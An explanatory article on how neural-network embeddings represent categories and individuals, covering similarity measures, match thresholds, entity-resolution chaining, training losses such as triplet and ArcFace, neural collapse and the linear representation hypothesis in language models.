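# Embeddings and identity in neural networks: how vectors encode what a thing is, and how that encoding is exploited

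## What an embedding is, and how closeness comes to stand for sameness

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network uses to represent an input such as a word, a photograph or a document. A model's embeddings all have the same length, so each can serve as the coordinates of a point, and all the points the model can produce make up its embedding space. Training arranges this space so that the distance between two points reflects how different the inputs are. For example, two photographs of the same person should be closer to each other than to a photograph of someone else. A program can then judge whether two photographs show the same person by calculating the distance between their embeddings.

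Much everyday software compares embeddings. Face-matching systems on phones and at border gates compare the embedding of the face in front of the camera with one on file. Search engines rank pages and pictures partly by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the query. Many chatbots search a collection of documents the same way and add the results to the language model's input before it answers.

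*Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on the automatic grading of students' answers, illustrates the idea by showing the words "dog", "cat" and "car" as points in space. "Dog" and "cat" are close together and "car" is off to one side, although "cat" and "car" differ by only one letter. The picture has three dimensions, whereas text embeddings usually have between 768 and 4,096. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) lists several models, including Gemini Embedding, which produces 3,072 numbers, and the larger version of Qwen3-Embedding, which produces 4,096. A longer input does not get a longer vector. For example, one model in *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) turns the whole abstract of a medical article into 768 numbers.

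### Three things that share the name

Engineers use the word "embedding" for three different things, and a language model contains all three. One is the vector that the model stores for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and looks up whenever that token comes in. The stored vector for "club" is therefore the same in a sentence about golf as in one about sandwiches.

Each layer of the network then recalculates the vector at every position in the text, using the surrounding words. After a few layers, "club" has one vector in the golf sentence and a different one in the sandwich sentence.

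The output vector represents the input as a whole, and it is the one that systems store and compare. A text model must combine many token vectors into this single vector, a step called pooling. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unusual texts, describes extracting a vector for each token and then pooling them. Older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe gave each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and their users pooled these vectors directly, according to *Position* (2025). The simplest way to pool vectors is to average them number by number. The result is called their centroid, so the centroid of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). A system that holds ten photographs of one employee can also use the centroid of their vectors as a single point to represent them all.

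Distances between vectors are only as meaningful as training has made them, so it matters which of these vectors a system compares. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, contrasted a face-recognition network built at Google with earlier systems. Those systems were trained to identify a fixed set of people, and their builders then used the vector from an inner layer, hoping it would also distinguish people outside that set. FaceNet was trained directly on the distances between its output vectors. With only 128 numbers per face, it reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the usual test at the time.

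### Measuring closeness

Take two vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and y = (y₁, …, yₙ). The Euclidean distance between them is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to n dimensions:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so repeating a document's contents several times does not affect it. This suits text because, as Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, such repetition changes little about what the document contains.

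Many systems, FaceNet among them, scale every embedding to length 1. The two measures then carry the same information, because for such unit vectors

d² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

and the neighbour with the smallest distance is always the neighbour with the largest cosine. Popular guides often recommend cosine similarity as the better choice for vectors with many dimensions. Schubert calls that a myth, on the strength of this equation.

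### The same kind of thing and the same thing

"Same" has two meanings in ordinary speech, which philosophers call qualitative and numerical identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties. A poodle and a Great Dane share the properties of dogs, but two poodles share more. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. "This is the dog that bit me" identifies an individual, while "this is a dog" only states its kind.

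Embeddings measure likeness, which comes in degrees, whereas being the same individual does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example of two photographs of a dog called Oscar, one taken when he was a puppy and the other when he was old and gray-muzzled. Both show the same dog, yet the puppy picture may well look more like a picture of his littermate than like the later picture of Oscar. A network that has to recognise individuals must still place the two pictures of Oscar close together, while one that only has to recognise dogs can place the whole litter close together.

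Programs usually decide what kind of thing a picture shows by nearest-neighbour search. The program embeds the new picture, finds the closest stored embeddings (five, say), and picks the most common label among them. If four of the five are labelled "dog", the answer is "dog". Another version, which needs less computation, compares the picture's embedding with one centroid for each category. Both methods always choose from the stored categories, so if those are only dogs and cats, they will label a photograph of a horse as one or the other.

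A system that recognizes individuals needs a match threshold, the minimum similarity at which it declares two inputs to be the same thing, because the right answer is often "nobody we know". *UniTSFace* (2023) states the rule for faces, which is that two samples show the same person if their similarity is at least t, and different people if it is less. Checking a traveller against a passport takes one such comparison. Identifying an unknown person takes a search for the nearest stored face, then a threshold to decide whether that face is near enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-search software in two modes with different thresholds. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), "investigation" uses a threshold of zero, so the search returns its best candidates however poor the likeness, and "identification" uses a threshold above zero.

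Schroff and colleagues showed a few pairs of faces in varied light and pose for which a threshold at a squared distance of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, correctly classified every pair as the same person or different people. That figure comes from one network and a handful of pictures. A high similarity threshold rejects genuine pairs, while a low one accepts false matches, which are pairs of different things that score above it. In NIST's one-to-one face tests, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, testers therefore choose a tolerable rate of false matches, set the threshold that achieves it, and count the genuine pairs that fall below.

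Someone also has to decide what counts as one thing. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes software that Pavani, Aluri and colleagues built at Walmart to find database records referring to the same real-world entity. In the paper's running example, two branches of a sushi restaurant count as two entities because the user wants one entry per location, but they would count as one if the user wanted one entry per brand. Pavani and colleagues call this a business decision, which they say software cannot infer from the data without examples that, in their experience, no organisation has.

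### Why matching does not chain

Suppose a system compares three faces, A, B and C, and its embeddings have only two dimensions. Each embedding is an arrow of length 1, at 10, 45 and 80 degrees from the horizontal:

A = (0.98, 0.17), B = (0.71, 0.71), C = (0.17, 0.98)

The match threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7.

| Pair | Angle between them | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Verdict at 0.7 |
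|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35° | 0.82 | 0.60 | match |
| B and C | 35° | 0.82 | 0.60 | match |
| A and C | 70° | 0.34 | 1.15 | no match |

B clearly matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. Identity is transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. So at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. A and C may show two people whom B happens to resemble, or one person in very different light, with B linking the two pictures.

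A stricter threshold makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Schubert derives the lowest similarity that two links can leave between the outer pair. If A and B have similarity a, and B and C have similarity b, then

cos(A, C) ≥ ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a and b both at 0.82, this gives 0.34, so the example above is the worst case for links of that strength. Two links that only just pass a threshold of 0.7 allow a value of −0.02, so the angle between A and C can be slightly more than 90 degrees. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62. To guarantee that it reaches 0.7, both links would need a similarity of at least 0.92.

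The example comes out the same whether we use the angle between two vectors or Euclidean distance, and both obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The rule only limits the distance from A to C to the sum of the two steps between them, which can be too long to count as close even when each step is short. The quantity 1 − cos(x, y), which programmers often call cosine distance, breaks the rule, but that is not the cause of the problem.

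Similarity is transitive to some extent. Arandjelović (2016), in *Learnt Quasi-Transitive Similarity for Retrieval from Large Collections of Faces*, observes that if A looks like B and B looks like C, then A and C are on average more alike than two people picked at random. The paper uses this to find videos of a person that a direct comparison ranks too low. Arandjelović calls the pattern statistical because A may resemble B in some features while B resembles C in others.

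Software that groups records often ignores the distinction. The system in *Unlocking the Power of Large Language Models for Multi-table Entity Matching* (2026) uses cosine similarity to find the closest record in each of the other tables, applies a threshold, and merges all records linked by a chain of matches. Pavani and colleagues measured the effects of such chaining. In their illustration, one record lists a restaurant called Sakura Sushi with a Portland address and phone number, a second lists the same name with a Seattle address and phone number, and a third has only the name. The third record matches the Portland record at 0.91 and the Seattle record at 0.88 because it contains nothing that conflicts with either. The software merges all three without comparing the Portland and Seattle records to each other.

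On a benchmark of 5 million records, chaining cut the F1 score for correct grouping from 0.667 to 0.002. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the software joins records that don't belong together and when it misses records that do. These scores come from trained matchers, some of which use embeddings as one input among several, rather than from cosine similarity alone, but any matcher that judges records pair by pair can produce the same chains.

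Chaining can also help. On Cora, a set of 1,879 bibliographic records, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 because it joined true duplicates that direct comparison had left apart. Pavani and colleagues suggest that chaining is safe when more than 90% of the pairs that the software joins without it are correct. But in their own results for a set of place names, chaining lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.771 even though 99% of those pairs were correct.

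To prevent this, the software checks two groups before merging them. It takes up to three records nearest the centroid of each group and compares every pair between the groups. If any pair fails to match, the groups stay separate. With this check, the score stayed at 0.667 on the 5 million records and rose to 0.972 on the place names. On a set of music records where the matcher was wrong about half the time, the score still fell from 0.540 to 0.277, compared with zero for unchecked chaining.

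### Inputs that somebody has altered on purpose

These errors all arise without anyone trying to cause them, whereas an adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still judge it correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term after its experiments showed that a change too small to see could alter a network's answer about a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and a copy that looks identical to the human eye, which it labels wrongly. In a system that compares embeddings, such a change can move the input across a match threshold. How an attacker finds the change depends on what the attacker knows, which is one of the criteria NIST (2025) uses to classify attacks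 on machine learning. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to calculate how each small alteration would change the output. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) notes that openly published models are especially exposed to this. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the results. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its weights, and can train a substitute network to practise on. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because the 2013 experiments also found that examples made for one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training data.

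## How training gives each category and individual its own region

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and the distances between its embeddings mean nothing. Training runs batches of examples through the network and, after each batch, changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. The software chooses these changes by calculating the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. The formula for the loss therefore determines which embeddings move closer together and which move apart.

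### Predicting neighbouring words

Word2vec, a program Google researchers released in 2013, learned an embedding for each word by predicting the words around it. Language models have since replaced it for most purposes, but its arithmetic is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Each word has two vectors: w for when it is the word in question, and c for when it appears as another word's neighbour. The dot product w · c (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) scores how likely the second word is to occur near the first. Turning these scores into exact probabilities would take a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a cheaper method called negative sampling. For each pair of neighbours in the text,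 the program picks n other words at random and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₙ)

Here c is the vector of the real neighbour, and c₁ to cₙ are the vectors of the random words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The first term grows as w turns towards c, and the others grow as w turns away from the random words' vectors. In the experiments, 5 to 20 random words per pair worked well for small collections of text, and 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones.

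Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process leads. They set the gradient to zero and found that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the best value of each dot product is

w · c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log n

where #(w, c) is the number of times the two words occur as neighbours, #(w) and #(c) are the number of pairs that contain each word in its role, and |D| is the total number of pairs. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 pairs, with "Paris" as the first word in 1,000 of them and "France" as the neighbour in 2,000. Chance alone would put them together twice. If they actually occur together 100 times, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. With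 five random words per pair, the target for the dot product is 3.9 − 1.6 = 2.3.

The formula also suggests why similar words get similar vectors. If "Paris" and "Lyon" had the same neighbours in the same proportions, they would need the same dot product with every context vector, and giving them the same embedding would achieve that. Real words share only some of their neighbours, and vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot produce every required dot product exactly. Training therefore approximates them, giving more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that the method brings similar words together, although they thought intuitively that it should.

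*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to modern language models, which learn by predicting the next token. In its simplified model of training, concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the statistics of the text.

### Sorting inputs into labelled categories

A network that sorts pictures into K categories ends in a layer that holds one class direction for each. Write h for the embedding of a picture and w₁ to w_K for the class directions. The network scores category j by the dot product wⱼ · h and converts the scores into probabilities:

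pⱼ = exp(wⱼ · h) / [exp(w₁ · h) + … + exp(w_K · h)]

Many networks also add a constant to each score, which does not affect the argument. If t is the true category, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log pₜ

It is zero when the network gives the true category a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Differentiating it with respect to h gives

∂L/∂h = p₁w₁ + … + p_Kw_K − wₜ

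To reduce the loss, h has to move in the opposite direction, which means by a small multiple of

(1 − pₜ) wₜ − (the sum of pⱼwⱼ over all the other categories)

Suppose the picture shows a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.4 and "car" 0.1. The step is then 0.5 w_dog − 0.4 w_cat − 0.1 w_car. It moves the embedding h towards the dog direction and away from the other two. The push away from "cat" is four times as strong as the push away from "car" because the network gave "cat" four times the probability. Training changes h only indirectly, through weights that all pictures share, so h follows this step only approximately.

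The same calculation also moves the class directions. It shifts wₜ towards the embedding, by a multiple of (1 − pₜ)h, and shifts every other wⱼ away from it, by a multiple of −pⱼh. Over many examples, each class direction and the embeddings of its category move closer together.

### Matching pictures to captions

Cross-entropy in this form needs a fixed list of categories. Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, use captions instead. One network embeds pictures, another embeds text, and both produce vectors of the same length, so that a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. A training batch contains N pictures with their captions. If uᵢ is the embedding of picture i and vᵢ that of its caption, all with length 1, the contrastive loss for that picture is

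Lᵢ = −log { exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / [exp(uᵢ · v₁ / τ) + … + exp(uᵢ · v_N / τ)] }

The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. The loss is cross-entropy again, with the captions in the batch as the class directions, so the gradient has the same form. Each picture moves towards its own caption and away from the others, especially those closest to it. A second loss, with pictures and captions swapped, does the same for each caption.

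As with the random words in word2vec, nobody checks that the other captions are wrong. If a batch contains two photographs of golden retrievers, the loss pushes each photograph away from the other's caption, even though that caption also fits.

The loss also depends only on relative similarity. Suppose τ = 0.01 and a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of three others. The right caption then gets a probability of 99.99%, and the loss is almost zero. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of 73 degrees, so the loss can be low even when a picture and its caption are far apart, as long as every other caption is slightly farther from the picture.

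### Neural collapse

In the cross-entropy gradient, the factor 1 − pₜ shrinks as training succeeds but never reaches zero, so the vectors keep moving after the network labels every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this late phase in image classifiers of three designs on seven sets of pictures, training 480 networks in all. They found four tendencies, which together they called neural collapse:

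- The embeddings of each category shrink towards a single point, their centroid.
- The centroids, measured from the average of all the embeddings, become equal in length and form equal angles with one another.
- Each class direction lines up with the centroid of its category.
- The network's answer becomes simply the category with the nearest centroid.

The size of the equal angles follows from a short calculation. Call the K centroids μ₁ to μ_K and their common length r. Since they are measured from their own average, they add up to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum. That squared length consists of K terms equal to r², one for each centroid, and K(K − 1) terms equal to r² cos θ, one for each ordered pair. Therefore

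K r² + K(K − 1) r² cos θ = 0, which gives cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement can give every pair of categories a lower cosine than this, so they are as far apart as they can all be at once.

Take K = 4. The cosine should be −1/3, an angle of 109.5 degrees, and these four vectors achieve it:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

Each of the four vectors has length √3, any two have a dot product of −1, and all four add up to zero. They point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Two dimensions are not enough, because only three vectors that are at least 109.5 degrees apart fit in 360 degrees. In general, K vectors of equal length, with equal angles between them and a sum of zero, take up exactly K − 1 dimensions. The last vector is minus the sum of the others, so it adds no dimension, but the equal angles ensure that each of the others adds one.

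| Categories | Cosine between centroids | Angle | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 2 |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° | 3 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 9 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 999 |

With many categories, "as far apart as possible" is thus barely more than perpendicular.

Under full collapse, the embeddings would no longer show which categories are alike. A classifier of dogs, cats and cars would have its three centroids 120 degrees apart, with dogs no nearer to cats than to cars. This is useful if the only task is to name the category, but it makes the embeddings worse for finding related things.

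Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new pictures and resistance to adversarial examples both improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that embeddings of the training pictures could collapse while those of new pictures did not, and that in several settings stronger collapse went with worse results on new pictures or new tasks. "Model collapse" is an unrelated phenomenon in which generative models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on synthetic data (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

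### Why language models do not collapse completely

A language model is also a classifier, and its categories are the tokens in its vocabulary. It cannot reach the arrangement above because it has far more categories than dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but uses vectors of 768 numbers. A language model's task also differs from labelling pictures because many different texts can precede the same word.

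*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured how far collapse goes in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method takes vectors from a layer near the output, one for each position in a text, groups them by the token that comes next, and sorts those tokens into ten broad categories. Under complete collapse, all the vectors that precede the same token would be identical, but in 13 of the models, differences among them accounted for 79–91% of the total variation. Differences between the ten categories accounted for only 4–12%. In GPT-2 XL, which had unusual geometry, the figures were 69% and 28%. Larger models were no closer to collapse than smaller ones.

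Abrahao argues that this variation is information the model needs. Suppose that "he" and "she" are the only two words in a category, and that the right choice depends on who was mentioned earlier. The model chooses by comparing its current vector with the class directions of the two words. If that vector were identical in every text, the odds of "he" against "she" would be identical too, so the vectors have to differ. For two words, Abrahao proves that

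D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where D is the mean squared distance of the vectors from their centroid, q is the average probability of the first word, I is the information that the context gives about which of the two to choose, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two class directions. When context makes no difference, I is zero and the vectors may collapse. The proof rules out full collapse wherever context matters, but it explains little of the amount of spread. Across 286 pairs of words, the spread in the direction that separates the two was typically 21 times the minimum that theory requires.

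The paper also corrects a common way of measuring collapse. The earlier calculation of −1/(K − 1) assumed only that the vectors add up to zero and have equal lengths, so any such set has that *average* cosine, whether or not its angles are equal. For example, four arrows of equal length pointing north, east, south and west have a cosine of 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposites. The average over the six pairs is −1/3, the same as for the tetrahedron. Abrahao withdrew some earlier results of the same project for this reason. The 2020 results on image classifiers are not affected, because Papyan and colleagues also checked that the individual angles became equal.

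Evidence on how the categories change during training is mixed. According to Abrahao, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that in artificial settings the semantic arrangement appears early and then steadily gives way to a symmetrical one. In Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout training, differences between categories rose to 15–21% of the variation within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds at that scale.

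### Losses for telling individuals apart

A face-recognition system has no class direction for people who weren't in its training pictures, so it depends on the distances between embeddings. The cross-entropy loss controls these distances only loosely. It requires each training face to score higher for the right person than for the others, and a face can meet that requirement even if its embedding is quite far from those of other pictures of the same person.

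Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet with the triplet loss instead. Each triplet contains an anchor picture a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of somebody else. If f(x) is the embedding of picture x, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The margin α, 0.2 in FaceNet, is how much farther the negative must be from the anchor than the positive is, measured in squared distance. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the gap is 0.1 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.1. Training then pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negative away until the gap reaches 0.2, when the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. One person's pictures can therefore stay spread out, which Schroff and colleagues considered an advantage over losses that draw them all to a single point.

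The choice of triplets matters because most already satisfy the margin, and the network learns nothing from those. Always taking the negative closest to the anchor could ruin training early on by making the network give every face the same output. This can happen because the loss is greater than α when the negative is closer than the positive, and putting all the faces at one point reduces it to α. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by using negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin.

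Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, returned to cross-entropy and added a margin to it. One reason was that the number of possible triplets explodes as a collection grows. ArcFace scales every embedding and class direction to length 1, so that only the angle θⱼ between the embedding and the class direction of person j matters. Its loss is

L = −log { exp(s cos(θₜ + m)) / [exp(s cos(θₜ + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θⱼ)] }

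with the sum running over everyone except the true person t. The scale s was 64, and the margin m was 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. During training, the formula treats each face as if it were 28.6 degrees farther from its own class direction than it is.

Suppose a face lies 40 degrees from its own class direction and 65 degrees from that of the only other person. Without the margin, the scores are 49.0 and 27.0, and the right person gets a probability of almost 1, so training hardly moves the embedding. With the margin, the first score drops to 23.3 and the probability to about 2%, so training keeps pulling the embedding strongly until it is much closer to its own class direction.

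Deng and colleagues compared several losses on the same network. The angles below come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of people who were not in the training set. The accuracy comes from a harder test, which matches frontal views of faces with profiles.

| Loss | Photograph to own centroid | Centroid to nearest other centroid | Accuracy, frontal against profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on angles, no margin | 34.0° | 65.6° | 89.8% |
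| The same, with an extra pull towards the own class direction | 12.9° | 26.3° | 93.8% |
| Triplet | 27.4° | 55.9° | 91.9% |
| ArcFace | 28.1° | 66.6° | 95.6% |

The extra pull made each person's region much narrower, but it also drew different people closer together. ArcFace narrowed the regions while keeping them apart. The angles in the first column are probably too small, because this collection has only 2.3 photographs per person on average, and the centroid of two photographs always lies near both.

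### Why strangers get their own region

FaceNet also separated people who were not in its training data. On about a million pictures of such people, with a threshold that accepted one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people, one version recognised 87.9% of the pairs that showed the same person. A smaller network improved from 76.3% with 2.6 million training pictures to 85.1% with 26 million, but only to 86.2% with 260 million.

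FaceNet was trained on images of about 8 million people, but its 128-dimensional space has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, too few for each person to have their own. The network therefore had to represent each person by a combination of properties that many faces share. A stranger's face also has such a combination.

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) is about tampering with a face model's weights, but it first describes the embeddings that training produces in an unmodified model, a public version of FaceNet with 512 dimensions. All the pictures of one person fall in a narrow cone that starts at the origin, and the cones of different people are almost perpendicular to each other.

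This is easy in high dimensions, where two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. Take one vector of length 1 as the first axis and choose a second at random. The cosine between them is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, where only 9% of random pairs come within 5 degrees of perpendicular, and 0.044 in 512 dimensions, where about 95% do. So if a stranger's cone points in a roughly random direction, it will be nearly perpendicular to almost everyone else's. Zehavi and colleagues infer from the success of such models on unseen people that the directions are roughly random.

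On Labeled Faces in the Wild, most angles between pictures of the same person fell below the match threshold and most angles between pictures of different people fell above it, so the model judged 99.35% of pairs correctly. Few of the same-person angles were close to zero, even though each person's pictures lie in a narrow cone, because in high dimensions most of a cone's points are near its edge. If two pictures are each 30 degrees from the centre of the cone, they almost certainly lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it, and the angle between them is about 41 degrees.

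The centroids of real faces only approximate random directions. If the centroids of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild were independent of each other, a typical one would be about 80 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Deng and colleagues measured 66.6 degrees, so the centroids are closer together than chance would predict. Zehavi and colleagues also ran their test using pairs of different people whom another network had placed close together. The two sets of angles then overlapped more, and accuracy fell to 94.85%.

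## How language models encode categories and named things

Language models are trained only to predict the next token. Unlike a face-recognition loss, which acts directly on the distances between embeddings of people's faces, this objective doesn't specify where a model should represent animals or baseball players. Most research on how models arrange such concepts starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal spaces.

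The idea became prominent with the word embeddings of 2013. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" came out close to "woman" minus "man", as if the same difference separated all male words from their female counterparts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that how well such arithmetic works depends on the test. With GloVe vectors, it answered 75% of the questions in one set of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% in a larger set.

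### What the hypothesis claims

"A concept is a direction" can mean at least three things, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set apart:

- As a displacement, it means that changing the concept always moves the vector the same way, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
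- As a measurement, it means that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, can read the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.
- As an intervention, it means that adding a certain vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone, for example by turning English output into French.

Park and colleagues proved how these are connected in the last layer of a language model. There, as in an image classifier, the model scores each possible next token y by the dot product of its class direction w_y with h, the vector for the text so far. The ratio of two probabilities then depends only on their two scores:

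log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (w_queen − w_king) · h

Suppose that, for every male–female pair, the difference between the class directions is a positive multiple of one vector u. Then u · h gives the log-odds of the female word against the male one, up to a positive factor that varies by pair, so u works as a probe. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by (w_queen − w_king) · v. To change only sex, v must have a positive dot product with u and a zero dot product with the difference vectors of every concept that can vary independently of sex, such as language. The vector used to measure a concept may therefore differ from the one used to change it.

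Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction, calculated from pairs of words, also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male–female direction did not. As they added more of the male–female vector after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

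These results don't establish how many concepts behave this way. A feature is any property of the input that a network represents. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but the weak one is very hard to refute because other features could still be directions even if one is not. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for each claim.

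How accurately a probe detects a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% accuracy.

### Why angles depend on the coordinates

The angle between two concept directions is hard to interpret, because a language model's training does not determine it. Suppose the class directions have two dimensions, the male–female difference is (1, 0) and the English–French difference is (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees. If we replace every class direction (x, y) by (x − y, y) and every text vector (a, b) by (a, a + b), each dot product is still xa + yb, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two differences are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The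 loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both versions. This problem does not arise for FaceNet and ArcFace, because their losses depend on the distances or angles themselves.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Two such models can thus have directions for the same concepts but different angles between those directions.

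An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one example. Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as sex and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assumed that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to

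⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the class directions, which records how they vary and which of their coordinates vary together. The effect is the same as "whitening" the space, which means rescaling it until the class directions spread equally in every direction, and then using the ordinary dot product. The assumption allows other inner products too, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they took a simple one.

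Under this rule, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another. Most of the exceptions made sense. Ten concepts about verb forms overlapped, as did four pairs of languages. Capitalisation overlapped with several of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

### "Animal", "mammal" and "dog"

Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each category its own vector, with a length as well as a direction. They required that adding the "animal" vector to h should make animal words more likely without favouring some animals over others. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with that vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero.

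Take a vocabulary of five words in five dimensions. "Dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "eagle", "robin" and "table" have their 1 in the third, fourth and fifth places. The centroid of the words in each category meets the requirement:

animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0)

mammal = (½, ½, 0, 0, 0)

dog = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Adding "animal" to h raises the scores of all four animals by ¼ and leaves the score of "table" unchanged, so the odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same. The differences that mark the subcategories are

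mammal − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼, 0)

dog − mammal = (½, −½, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of "animal" with the first difference is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The second difference is perpendicular to both. "Dog" is therefore the sum of three perpendicular parts: one for being an animal, one for being a mammal rather than another animal, and one for being a dog rather than another mammal.

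Park and colleagues proved that these right angles follow whenever exact category vectors exist. Adding the "animal" vector must not change the odds of a mammal relative to a bird, so it has to be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors.

The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron, though not necessarily a regular one like the tetrahedron in neural collapse. Each edge is the difference between the vectors for two kinds of animal, so the whole solid is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

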